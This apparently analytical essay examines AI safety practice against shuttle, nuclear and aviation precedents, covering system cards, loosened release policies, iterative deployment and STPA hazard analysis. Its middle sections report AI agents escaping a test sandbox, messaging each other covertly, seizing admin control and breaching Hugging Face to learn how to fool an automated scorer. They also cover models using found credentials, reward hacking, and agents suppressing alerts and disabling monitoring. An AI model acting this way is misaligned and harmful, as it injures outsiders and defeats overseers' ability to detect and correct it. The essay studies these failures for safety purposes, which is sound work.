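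OpenAI's system cards show how the routine worked. One of its tests, PersonQA, measures how often a model makes something up when asked for facts about public figures. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, released nine days before the GPT-4o update was complete, the rate was 16 percent for the older model o1, 33 percent for o3 and 48 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and o3 also gave more correct answers than o1. The company released both models and said more research was needed to understand the result.

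This resembles an O-ring review, including the unexplained cause, but by the next system card OpenAI was plainly trying to reduce the fault. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning version made 65 percent fewer factual errors than o3. OpenAI had also begun to publish a sycophancy score, which fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. The two cards used different tests for invented facts, so those figures can't be compared directly.

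OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o itself is less reassuring. It removed the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived, then restored it for paying customers within days after users protested, and kept it available until February 2026. By then OpenAI had a test for the fault and knew that the older model did much worse on it. It offered the model anyway because people wanted it. There were decent reasons to do so, since some users had come to depend on GPT-4o and were distressed to lose it, but OpenAI had listed that dependence as one of the dangers in May.

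Anthropic has used its cards to track another fault, reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing code that just returned the expected answers. The company had only partly corrected this before release. Three months later it reported that on its tests this behavior had fallen by 67 percent in Claude Opus 4 and 69 percent in Claude Sonnet 4.

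In February 2026, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a related problem. The model was sometimes too eager to finish its work, and in one case it used another person's access credentials, which it had found by accident. Anthropic wrote that some kinds of misbehavior had increased, but not enough to affect its decision to release the model. In April, the card for Claude Mythos Preview reported rare cases in which the model took reckless measures on difficult tasks. By then Anthropic was giving its models more access and less supervision, so a fault that occurred just as often could do more harm.

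Most cards also include tests with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, and no developer expects its model to resist all of them. So for some flaws, releasing a model with a known failure rate is normal in the everyday sense. It is normalization of deviance only if the accepted rate has grown. Readers can seldom tell from the cards whether it has, because developers change their tests from one model to the next and rarely state what rate would have been too high.

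### A standard to deviate from

That missing figure supports a serious objection to applying Vaughan's concept to AI at all. The first scorched O-ring departed from the shuttle's design whether or not anyone treated it as a deviation, but nobody ever specified that a language model would invent no facts. If a 33 percent rate doesn't depart from any specification, accepting it may be unwise, but it doesn't count as accepting a deviation.

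The objection is weaker than it was a few years ago. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how a model should behave, and since 2023 several developers have published thresholds for dangerous abilities, along with the safeguards required before release for a model that crosses them. A release without those safeguards would be a deviation in Vaughan's sense. However, the thresholds mostly concern catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and do not cover invented facts or flattery. OpenAI's new approval rules cover these but leave the decision to judgment, and without a numerical threshold it is difficult to notice that judgment has become more lenient.

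A developer can also change its thresholds. On April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI published a new version of the policy that sets its thresholds, the Preparedness Framework. The new version removed the threshold for persuasion. This probably made no difference to o3, since OpenAI had rated o1's persuasion risk below the level that would have blocked a release. The new version also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

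Anthropic's change the following month is closer to the shuttle case. On May 14 it narrowed the security standard that its most capable models would have to meet. The standard had required protection against theft by Anthropic's own employees, but it no longer covered employees with access to the systems that handle a model's files. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that a company should not weaken a standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic had recorded the amendment in the policy's public change log, and the rest of the standard was still stricter than anything it had applied before. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped an earlier promise to stop training if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors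 continued.

A public change log is better than anything the shuttle program had, but an openly recorded exception can still be part of normalization. Most of NASA's exceptions were on record too. A 1977 rule required the shuttle to be able to survive the failure of any one part in most of its systems. By late 1982, tests had convinced NASA that it could not rely on the second O-ring, so the joint no longer met the rule. The Presidential Commission found that an official waived the rule for the joint on March 28, 1983, a week before the shuttle's sixth flight. Two NASA managers said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, though the official who signed it denied this.

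NASA relaxed its rule just after learning that the joint was more dangerous than it had thought. An AI developer may have better reasons for a change, such as evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary, but if the change comes days before a release that depends on it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer had such reasons. A developer could address this by setting its requirements before it starts testing a model and applying any later relaxation only to the next model.

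## The 2026 OpenAI test incident: research itself as a hazardous operation

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. OpenAI was running the evaluation for safety reasons, to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need.

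In this incident the research was itself the hazardous operation, a case that INSAG's questions for research organizations do not cover. It therefore tests whether advance hazard analysis can work for an experiment, and whether a research organization learns from its near misses.

### What OpenAI reviewed beforehand

OpenAI calls the evaluation "routine testing" in its technical report on the incident. Neither the report's timeline nor its plan of action mentions a risk review of the evaluation before it ran. One may have taken place, although OpenAI would have had some reason to mention it.

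OpenAI had reviewed the environment, if not the experiment. It had tested the sandbox, the isolated virtual computer in which an agent works, and had designed the controls around it partly to prevent unauthorized network activity. But some research tasks needed to download software, so OpenAI balanced security against usefulness based on the threat as it understood it at the time. A standing approval of this kind is reasonable for equipment that stays the same, but OpenAI was using the environment for successive models, each of which might be better at escaping than the last.

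Several features of the evaluation might have worried a reviewer. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and it let some agents reason for far longer than any customer can. ExploitGym's makers had suggested that some of the test's tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. During the incident, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

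Hazard analysis as Dobbe describes it only requires a reviewer to recognize a dangerous state, such as a model that is skilled at hacking and has no safeguards, an unsolvable task, plenty of time and an indirect connection to the outside world. The reviewer doesn't need to predict the agents' exact route, which nobody could have done in this case because it ran partly through undiscovered software flaws. Some chemists write an analysis of about this depth in their laboratory notebooks before an experiment. OpenAI could not write one by hand for every training run and test, but it could have done so for the few in which it deliberately removed a capable model's safeguards.

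### The monitoring that OpenAI wasn't using

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehavior, might have caught the agents early. They covered many of the company's main reinforcement learning runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not run them on these evaluations.

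OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the product safeguards, since a filter that blocks hacking would interfere with a test of hacking. The Chernobyl crew had also disabled protective systems to run their test. But a monitor that only observes doesn't change the score, so the same reason doesn't explain why OpenAI ran the test without one. OpenAI attributes the omission to having focused its monitoring on staff's everyday use of coding agents rather than on research.

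OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may overstate what its July system could have done, because OpenAI has since used the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behavior. Agents may also interfere with the monitors. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the state's account of an October disclosure in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

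### Three warnings in six weeks

In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for other agents in a shared software service, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation that were using the same service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

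The service then crashed on July 4 under the agents' heavy use. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the holes they knew about and told the software's maker. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet.

The responders handled the software fault competently and repaired what the agents had broken, but the same kind of agents went back to the same kind of task. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or didn't grasp its significance, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had traced it in June.

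The June alert closely resembled the larger accident, though in AI training it is often unclear whether a small mishap does. It involved the same evaluation and the same shared service, and the agents were already cooperating without permission. This information did not reach the people who decided whether to resume. OpenAI's warnings failed to pass between its own teams, unlike United's 1974 warning, which failed to reach another airline. This supports Kroll and colleagues' view that disasters come more from ordinary organizational failures than from AI's novelty.

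Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. A responder on June 27 may have seen many agents behave oddly without doing harm. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by May METR had documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. Such incidents should have made staff more alert, but when they are frequent and have no serious consequences, they can also lead to normalization of deviance.

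OpenAI's training records contained another warning, but the company did not look for it until after the incident. It then reviewed millions of transcripts and found that agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent told to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which would have looked like progress to anyone watching only the scores.

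### Who could stop a run

OpenAI has not said who had final authority when the on-call staff gave their advice on June 27, or who approved the restart on July 7. It has promised clearer rules on both points, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

It also took OpenAI about a week to learn what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to begin stopping the evaluation. On July 20 they connected the evaluation to the attack, and OpenAI told the public a day later.

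The most important change since then is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This shifts the burden of proof. In June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule is close to INSAG's instruction to stop and think, but it applies only to severe alerts, which makes it usable in research.

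OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym, shut down the prototype, and stopped training both it and the models derived from it. It said it would approve restarts case by case, with network restrictions and monitoring. This amounts to the advance review that OpenAI didn't mention in its account of July. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and at the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI acknowledged significant cost and delay. Here it put safety ahead of research progress, but only after an accident and when several states were already asking questions.

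### Anthropic looks through its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. On July 30, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. TechSpot reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found the incidents in six. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

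Spot checks would probably have missed these cases, since someone who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. By September Anthropic had counted four incidents. It had also scanned many more transcripts, using Claude to review 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

The same outside partner, Irregular, had built all four evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the models connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. A check before each run, such as trying to load a web page from inside the test environment, might well have caught the faulty configuration. OpenAI's problem was harder because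 its agents had to break through existing controls.

Anthropic first described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as quoted by Forkast. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) It later conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned". Both descriptions are probably right, but their order affects what a company learns, because one that stops at the configuration error will fix only the connection, much as OpenAI's responders rebuilt their software service in July.

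Commercial haste can't fully explain these incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell. The institute had intentionally given the model internet access.

In all these cases the harm arose during research, not from a product in use by customers, and it fell on outsiders. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and did not know about it. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. A review of only the risks to the developer and its future customers would have left out the people who were harmed.

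### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and arranged conversations with staff. They write that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

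The short inquiry still produced a different account of the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find the test's answers online. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the investigators concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI's shorter public account also mentions this motive but gives it less weight. The difference matters in practice because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

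The inquiry's scope was narrow. Greenblatt (2026) says it covered July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined, although the version of the report on Redwood's website gives June 26 as the start date. Either way, the inquiry left out the signs in late May. More importantly, the three investigators studied the agents' behavior, not the staff's. OpenAI's own report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company said it was reviewing its handling of such incidents separately. Nobody independent has published an account of why the June run continued or how the July restart happened. Vaughan and the Columbia board spent most of their effort on questions like these.

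Some critics objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation, but METR told Fortune that OpenAI had set an "excellent precedent". METR is a small nonprofit that depends on companies for access, so it has reasons to be polite, but the praise is fair. No law required OpenAI to give outside investigators access, and few companies of any kind share the raw records of an accident with outsiders within weeks.

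METR had asked for much more before its report came out. It wanted companies to log serious incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would interview staff, run the models involved, read complete transcripts and search the training data for earlier examples. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

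### The powers of an air accident board

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates whether or not the airline agrees. Its staff can enter the site, take the wreckage and flight recorders, inspect company records and compel testimony. The board sets the scope of the investigation and publishes its own findings, usually after a year or more. It can also investigate serious incidents in which nobody died.

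Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer normally take part in the board's investigations, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but they work under the board's lead investigator. An AI inquiry could likewise use OpenAI's staff and remain independent, provided someone else decided what to look at. It would be easier than a crash investigation in one way, because OpenAI has kept copies of the prototype in restricted storage and investigators could run it again under the same conditions, which is impossible with a wrecked aircraft.

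Air accident boards also separate learning from punishment. The American board cannot issue fines or enforce its recommendations, and federal law keeps its conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages. OpenAI's investigation had no such protection. Its technical report describes CrowdStrike, the security company that helped check the findings, as one of the experts hired to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement to keep an investigation confidential in case of litigation. It is prudent for OpenAI, but it may prevent other developers from learning some of the lessons.

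### Whether European law covers a test

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A related exemption covers models built solely for scientific research. These exemptions are sensible for most research, since a failed experiment seldom hurts anyone outside the laboratory. The first exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and OpenAI had planned an isolated test.

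Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin when a model goes on the market, which OpenAI's prototype never did. Lawyers in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue more broadly that exempting models not yet on the market puts testing out of the regulators' reach.

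The European Commission seems unwilling to accept this. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, asked the Commission to quickly clarify its reading and said the law would need updating if the exemption was that broad. On the wording alone, the companies appear to have the better case for a pure research prototype, but their case is weaker for models they sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and only one of the three models in Anthropic's July disclosure was purely internal.

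Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. Officials found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. According to that report, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

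### California's suit

California instead relied on general laws that have no exemption for research. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging unfair business practices and the creation of a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

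OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office. Anthropic's incidents support his first point. But if every major laboratory knew of the problem, the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable is harder to dispute. Given what OpenAI's staff had seen by July 5, that claim is fairly strong for an escape onto the internet, but it is less clear that anyone could have foreseen an intrusion on this scale.

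The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both, the penalty would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, though courts can count violations in other ways. An order on how OpenAI runs its tests could matter much more, because it might give a court power over experiments, which no safety regulator clearly has.

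The suit may also discourage the openness needed to learn from near misses. Much of the public evidence that OpenAI missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself, which published a timeline in August and admitted that it should have acted sooner on some early signals. A developer's lawyers will now probably advise it to publish less about its next incident, unless the law protects what it reports to an accident board.

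## Iterative deployment against advance hazard review

An organization can make a hazardous technology safer by looking for faults before using it, or by using it with some care and fixing what goes wrong. Every AI developer does some of both. OpenAI made learning from use an official principle. In October 2026, David Robinson, who had overseen the writing of the company's safety reports, resigned and said the time for trial and error was over.

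### From GPT-2 to "learn from the current system"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam or false news, so it first released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, a medium version followed in May, a large one in August and the largest in November.

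OpenAI's report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps between releases left time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's plan to "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones". In August OpenAI said that it might not release the largest version if the large one was used maliciously, or because of something an outside partner found. When it did release the largest, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse but admitted that it could not know of every threat. By then several outside researchers had copied GPT-2 in whole or in part, which limited the effect of holding a model back.

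In 2025 OpenAI gave a different account of this episode. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, to arrive in one sudden jump. People who expect a jump can only practice for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, which OpenAI wrote it had done with GPT-2. The company now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, in which case the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system".

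Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected to this history. Fortune (2025) reported his view that releasing the model in steps and sharing the lessons was already iterative deployment, and that none of it depended on expecting a jump. The record mostly supports him, but the release was partly a rehearsal. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Brundage's larger worry was that if people remember the caution of 2019 as a mistake, anyone who wants to delay a release may have to prove that the danger is certain and immediate.

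OpenAI restated its policy in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had given staff limited, monitored use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When it replayed some of the situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI judged the remaining cases minor and restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so developers also need limited use, monitoring and a way to pause.

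This is a good example of what iterative deployment can do. OpenAI published it on July 20, the day its staff linked the break-in at Hugging Face to one of the company's own evaluations.

### Robinson's essay and OpenAI's reply

Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, so he knew the company's advance reviews firsthand. His essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" appeared in The Atlantic on October 3.

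The OpenAI safety employee who resigned granted that the company had thrived by trial and error, but wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He also argued that the stakes of these failures grow with the technology's capabilities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). His evidence included the Hugging Face break-in. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with redundant safeguards and slow planning, so that an ordinary human mistake does not lead to disaster.

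Much of Robinson's essay is about staffing and pace. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but so busy with launches that they seldom had time to consider larger changes. He thought much of the incentive to change would have to come from outside the companies.

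The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports the core of OpenAI's reply, that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. OpenAI did not defend trial and error by name. Its spokesperson, Pusateri, also listed tighter security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that detects problems earlier in training. Constantin notes that OpenAI shelved a planned launch of Astra that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which supports the claim about holding models back.

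The two sides' stated positions are close. OpenAI's 2025 statement also cites nuclear power and aerospace as models for layered defenses. They differ over when the layers should be in place. Several of the improvements Pusateri listed were still under way in October, after the incidents that had shown the need for them, and Robinson was complaining about that order of events.

### Wildavsky and "trial without error"

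In *Searching for Safety* (1988), a classic defense of learning from mistakes, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky opposed the rule that nobody should try anything new until someone has shown that it will do no harm. Nobody can show this without trying, he argued, so the rule forbids almost everything, including new things that would have made people safer. He contrasted anticipation, preventing dangers before they appear, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and to recover from them. A society that relies on anticipation spends money on many predicted dangers, most of which never arrive, while one that keeps its resources free can spend them on the danger that does. Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people understand a danger well and can predict it, but he thought this was uncommon.

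His book's chapter on nuclear plants, written with Elizabeth Nichols, argues that adding safety devices and rules can make a plant less safe, because each addition brings complexity and new work for the staff. The industry that Robinson holds up as a model also learned much from its own accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators founded a body to inspect one another's plants and share lessons, and the idea of safety culture came out of the Chernobyl accident.

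However, that history also supports Robinson's position, because anticipation limited the damage at Three Mile Island. A containment building, designed before anyone had needed it, kept nearly all the radioactive material inside, so the industry could learn from the error without great harm.

La Porte and Consolini, the high-reliability researchers, wrote in 1991 about organizations that have to work by "trial without error". An air traffic control center cannot find out by experiment how close two airliners can fly. One bad error would do more harm than any lesson could justify, and the public might not allow another trial. These organizations still learn from drills and small slips. They can work this way largely because they know their technology almost completely, and AI developers do not. Wildavsky would have said that people who know so little should rely on resilience, but he was thinking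 of societies that would survive their errors and be able to recover.

### When trial and error is safe

Wildavsky quoted the philosopher Robert Goodin in order to disagree with him. Goodin had argued in 1980 that trial and error is appropriate only if the errors will be small and people can recognize and correct them immediately. He thought nuclear power failed this test, partly because radiation can cause illness many years later. If a technology changes with every release, trial and error also requires that failures be informative about the next version and that repairs outpace the growth of the hazard.

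When developers learn from failures in deployment, those failures need to be small because each one harms someone. The amount of harm depends on what the model can access as well as on how many people use it.

Failures also have to be visible, or a developer will keep releasing models with the same fault. OpenAI noticed the flattery in its GPT-4o update within days because it appeared in ordinary conversation. A flaw that a model hides would take longer to find. Robinson pointed out that models are getting better at recognizing tests and may act differently in real use. If they do, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because it mostly shows how the model behaves under observation.

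Whether a developer can reverse a release depends largely on how it distributes the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it within a day, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. GPT-2 was a download, so releasing the small version first made particular sense. Even a company that controls the model can't always undo its actions. During the limited trial that OpenAI described in July, its long-running model submitted a research result to a public website without permission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but outsiders had already seen it and used the idea in their own work. This did no harm because the result was only a faster way to train a small model, but a stolen password or the recipe for a toxin would be just as hard to take back.

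One model's failure is informative about the next if the two models are similar enough. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones.

A little algebra shows how fast repairs have to work. Suppose that each release makes a typical failure more harmful by a fraction g, and that repairs between releases remove a fraction r of the failures. If the expected harm from the first release is H₀, then after n more releases it is

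Hₙ = H₀ × [(1 + g)(1 − r)]ⁿ

Harm falls over time only if the term in square brackets is below 1, which requires r to exceed g/(1 + g). If a typical failure becomes twice as harmful with each release, g is 1, and repairs must remove more than half of all failures every time. Over ten releases, removing 60 percent each time would cut expected harm to about a tenth, while removing 40 percent would raise it about sixfold. Robinson's claim that failures are growing in scale implies that developers' r is below the required threshold. Neither he nor OpenAI has published figures that would show whether it is.

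The formula leaves out failures that nobody can repair. If each release carries a probability p of an irreversible disaster, the probability of at least one disaster in n releases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent and 100 launches, the total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A risk that looks tolerable at each launch becomes more likely than not over the series. Over the 12 launches Robinson oversaw, the total would have been about 11 percent. At his pace, one company would take 29 years to reach 100 launches, but five companies together would take less than six. To keep the total risk over 100 launches below 10 percent, p would have to be about 0.1 percent.

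The 1 percent figure is invented and held constant across releases. If developers reduced the risk by 5 percent with each release, the total risk over 100 releases would be about 18 percent instead of 63. They would have to learn how to do this from smaller failures with similar causes or from analysis done beforehand, rather than from the disaster itself.

### A hazard analysis of a coding agent

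One method for such analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She and John Thomas set out its four steps in a 2018 handbook. Analysts using older methods mostly look for parts that might break. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or machine gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, even though every part may be working as designed.

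For example, a coding agent might maintain software for an online shop, editing code and running commands under an engineer's supervision. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as the permanent loss of customers' orders. They then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses and turn each into a constraint, as in Dobbe's account of hazard analysis. One hazard is that the agent can delete live data that has no separate backup, so the constraint is that it must never be able to delete the only copy.

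The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The engineer gives the agent instructions and can pause it, and the agent gives commands to the shop's computers. Information flows back from the computers to the agent and from the agent to the engineer. Drawing the diagram is often informative in itself, and here it shows that the engineer learns what the agent has done mainly from the agent's own summary.

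In the third step, the analysts take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. The method provides four standard ways. For the engineer's command to pause the agent, they might look like this:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent goes on deleting live orders |
| Giving it causes the harm | The agent is halfway through moving the orders and leaves them split between two databases |
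| It comes too late or too early | The engineer pauses the agent after it has overwritten the backup |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The engineer restarts the agent before anyone knows why it was deleting orders |

People who think of a pause button as a pure safeguard could easily miss the second row.

The last step is to ask why each of these might happen. The engineer may fail to pause the agent because the agent's summary mistakenly described the live database as test data. Or an alert may go to someone without the authority to act. Each explanation suggests a remedy, such as showing the engineer the actual commands or giving the agent a password that does not allow it to delete live data.

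The analysts did not need to know how the neural network works, because they assumed that the agent might give any available command at any time and for any reason. But the method depends on the diagram being complete, and an agent skilled at hacking can create connections that nobody drew. For such an agent, the analysts would have to include every system it might reach, even shared software that nobody regards as part of the experiment.

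### Trials with AI teams

For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani, Renee Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they managed social and ethical risks, then showed them STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, which goes through a system part by part. The practitioners' existing processes were disjointed and inconsistent, and the researchers concluded that either method could give them structure. The main obstacle to using the methods was the fast pace of machine learning work. However, the practitioners were giving first reactions and had not yet tried the methods on their own products.

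Some of the same researchers then applied both methods to a text-to-image system. They examined data preparation, the image model's connections to other models, and customer use. They found technical and social hazards in the interactions between models, between the product and its users, and between development teams. Testing the image model alone would have missed many of these. In 2024 Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon tried STPA on three kinds of system, ranging from linear regression to a generative model of the type behind chatbots. They reported that the method's main steps still applied with a few adaptations, despite the opacity of the larger models.

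The closest trial to frontier work is Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). Mylius took a published safety argument for an AI agent used inside a company, which Korbak had written with colleagues before he joined OpenAI, and derived a list of unsafe commands from it. He traced how some of these could arise and found causes that a less structured analysis could miss. He also noted that frontier developers did not describe any such structured method in their safety frameworks, and suggested that language models could do part of the work. That would ease the problem of pace, although using a model to help analyze its own successor adds another interaction that the analysis must cover.

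These studies show that STPA can find hazards in AI systems, but none followed a product long enough to show whether the analysis prevented an accident. Nuclear power offers somewhat better evidence. The Electric Power Research Institute had different teams analyze a real plant design with different methods. Leveson reports that only STPA found the cause of an accident that had happened at the plant, which the analysts had not known about. She invented the method, so she is not a neutral source, but this is the right kind of test. AI developers could copy it by giving analysts the design of last year's test environment and seeing whether they find what later went wrong.

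### Failures nobody can list and failures that come once

Critics of advance review say that nobody can list the ways a system might fail without understanding how it works. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, writes that before engineers trust a device that must not fail, they know exactly what it should do in every situation that matters and what loads, temperatures and attackers it will face. They also use models to calculate the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of each component, allowing for broken parts, and can confidently predict that it will work. Nobody can supply this knowledge for a language model, so a developer that copied a nuclear plant's procedures would lack the knowledge those procedures depend on.

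The objection is right about a model's behavior, which is why OpenAI keeps finding things its tests missed. It is weaker against an analysis that starts from losses, since the online shop can keep a backup out of the agent's reach without any theory of neural networks. This becomes harder as a model's reach grows, because very few losses can be ruled out for a model that can work on any computer. Byrnes's standard also doesn't support deploying first. If engineers would refuse to rely on a device they understood so poorly, having customers find its faults would not change their minds.

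The opposite objection is that developers cannot use deployment to learn about a failure that can happen only once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, makes this objection in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. MIRI argues that, given a decent chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that. It says OpenAI instead treats the same uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and learn along the way.

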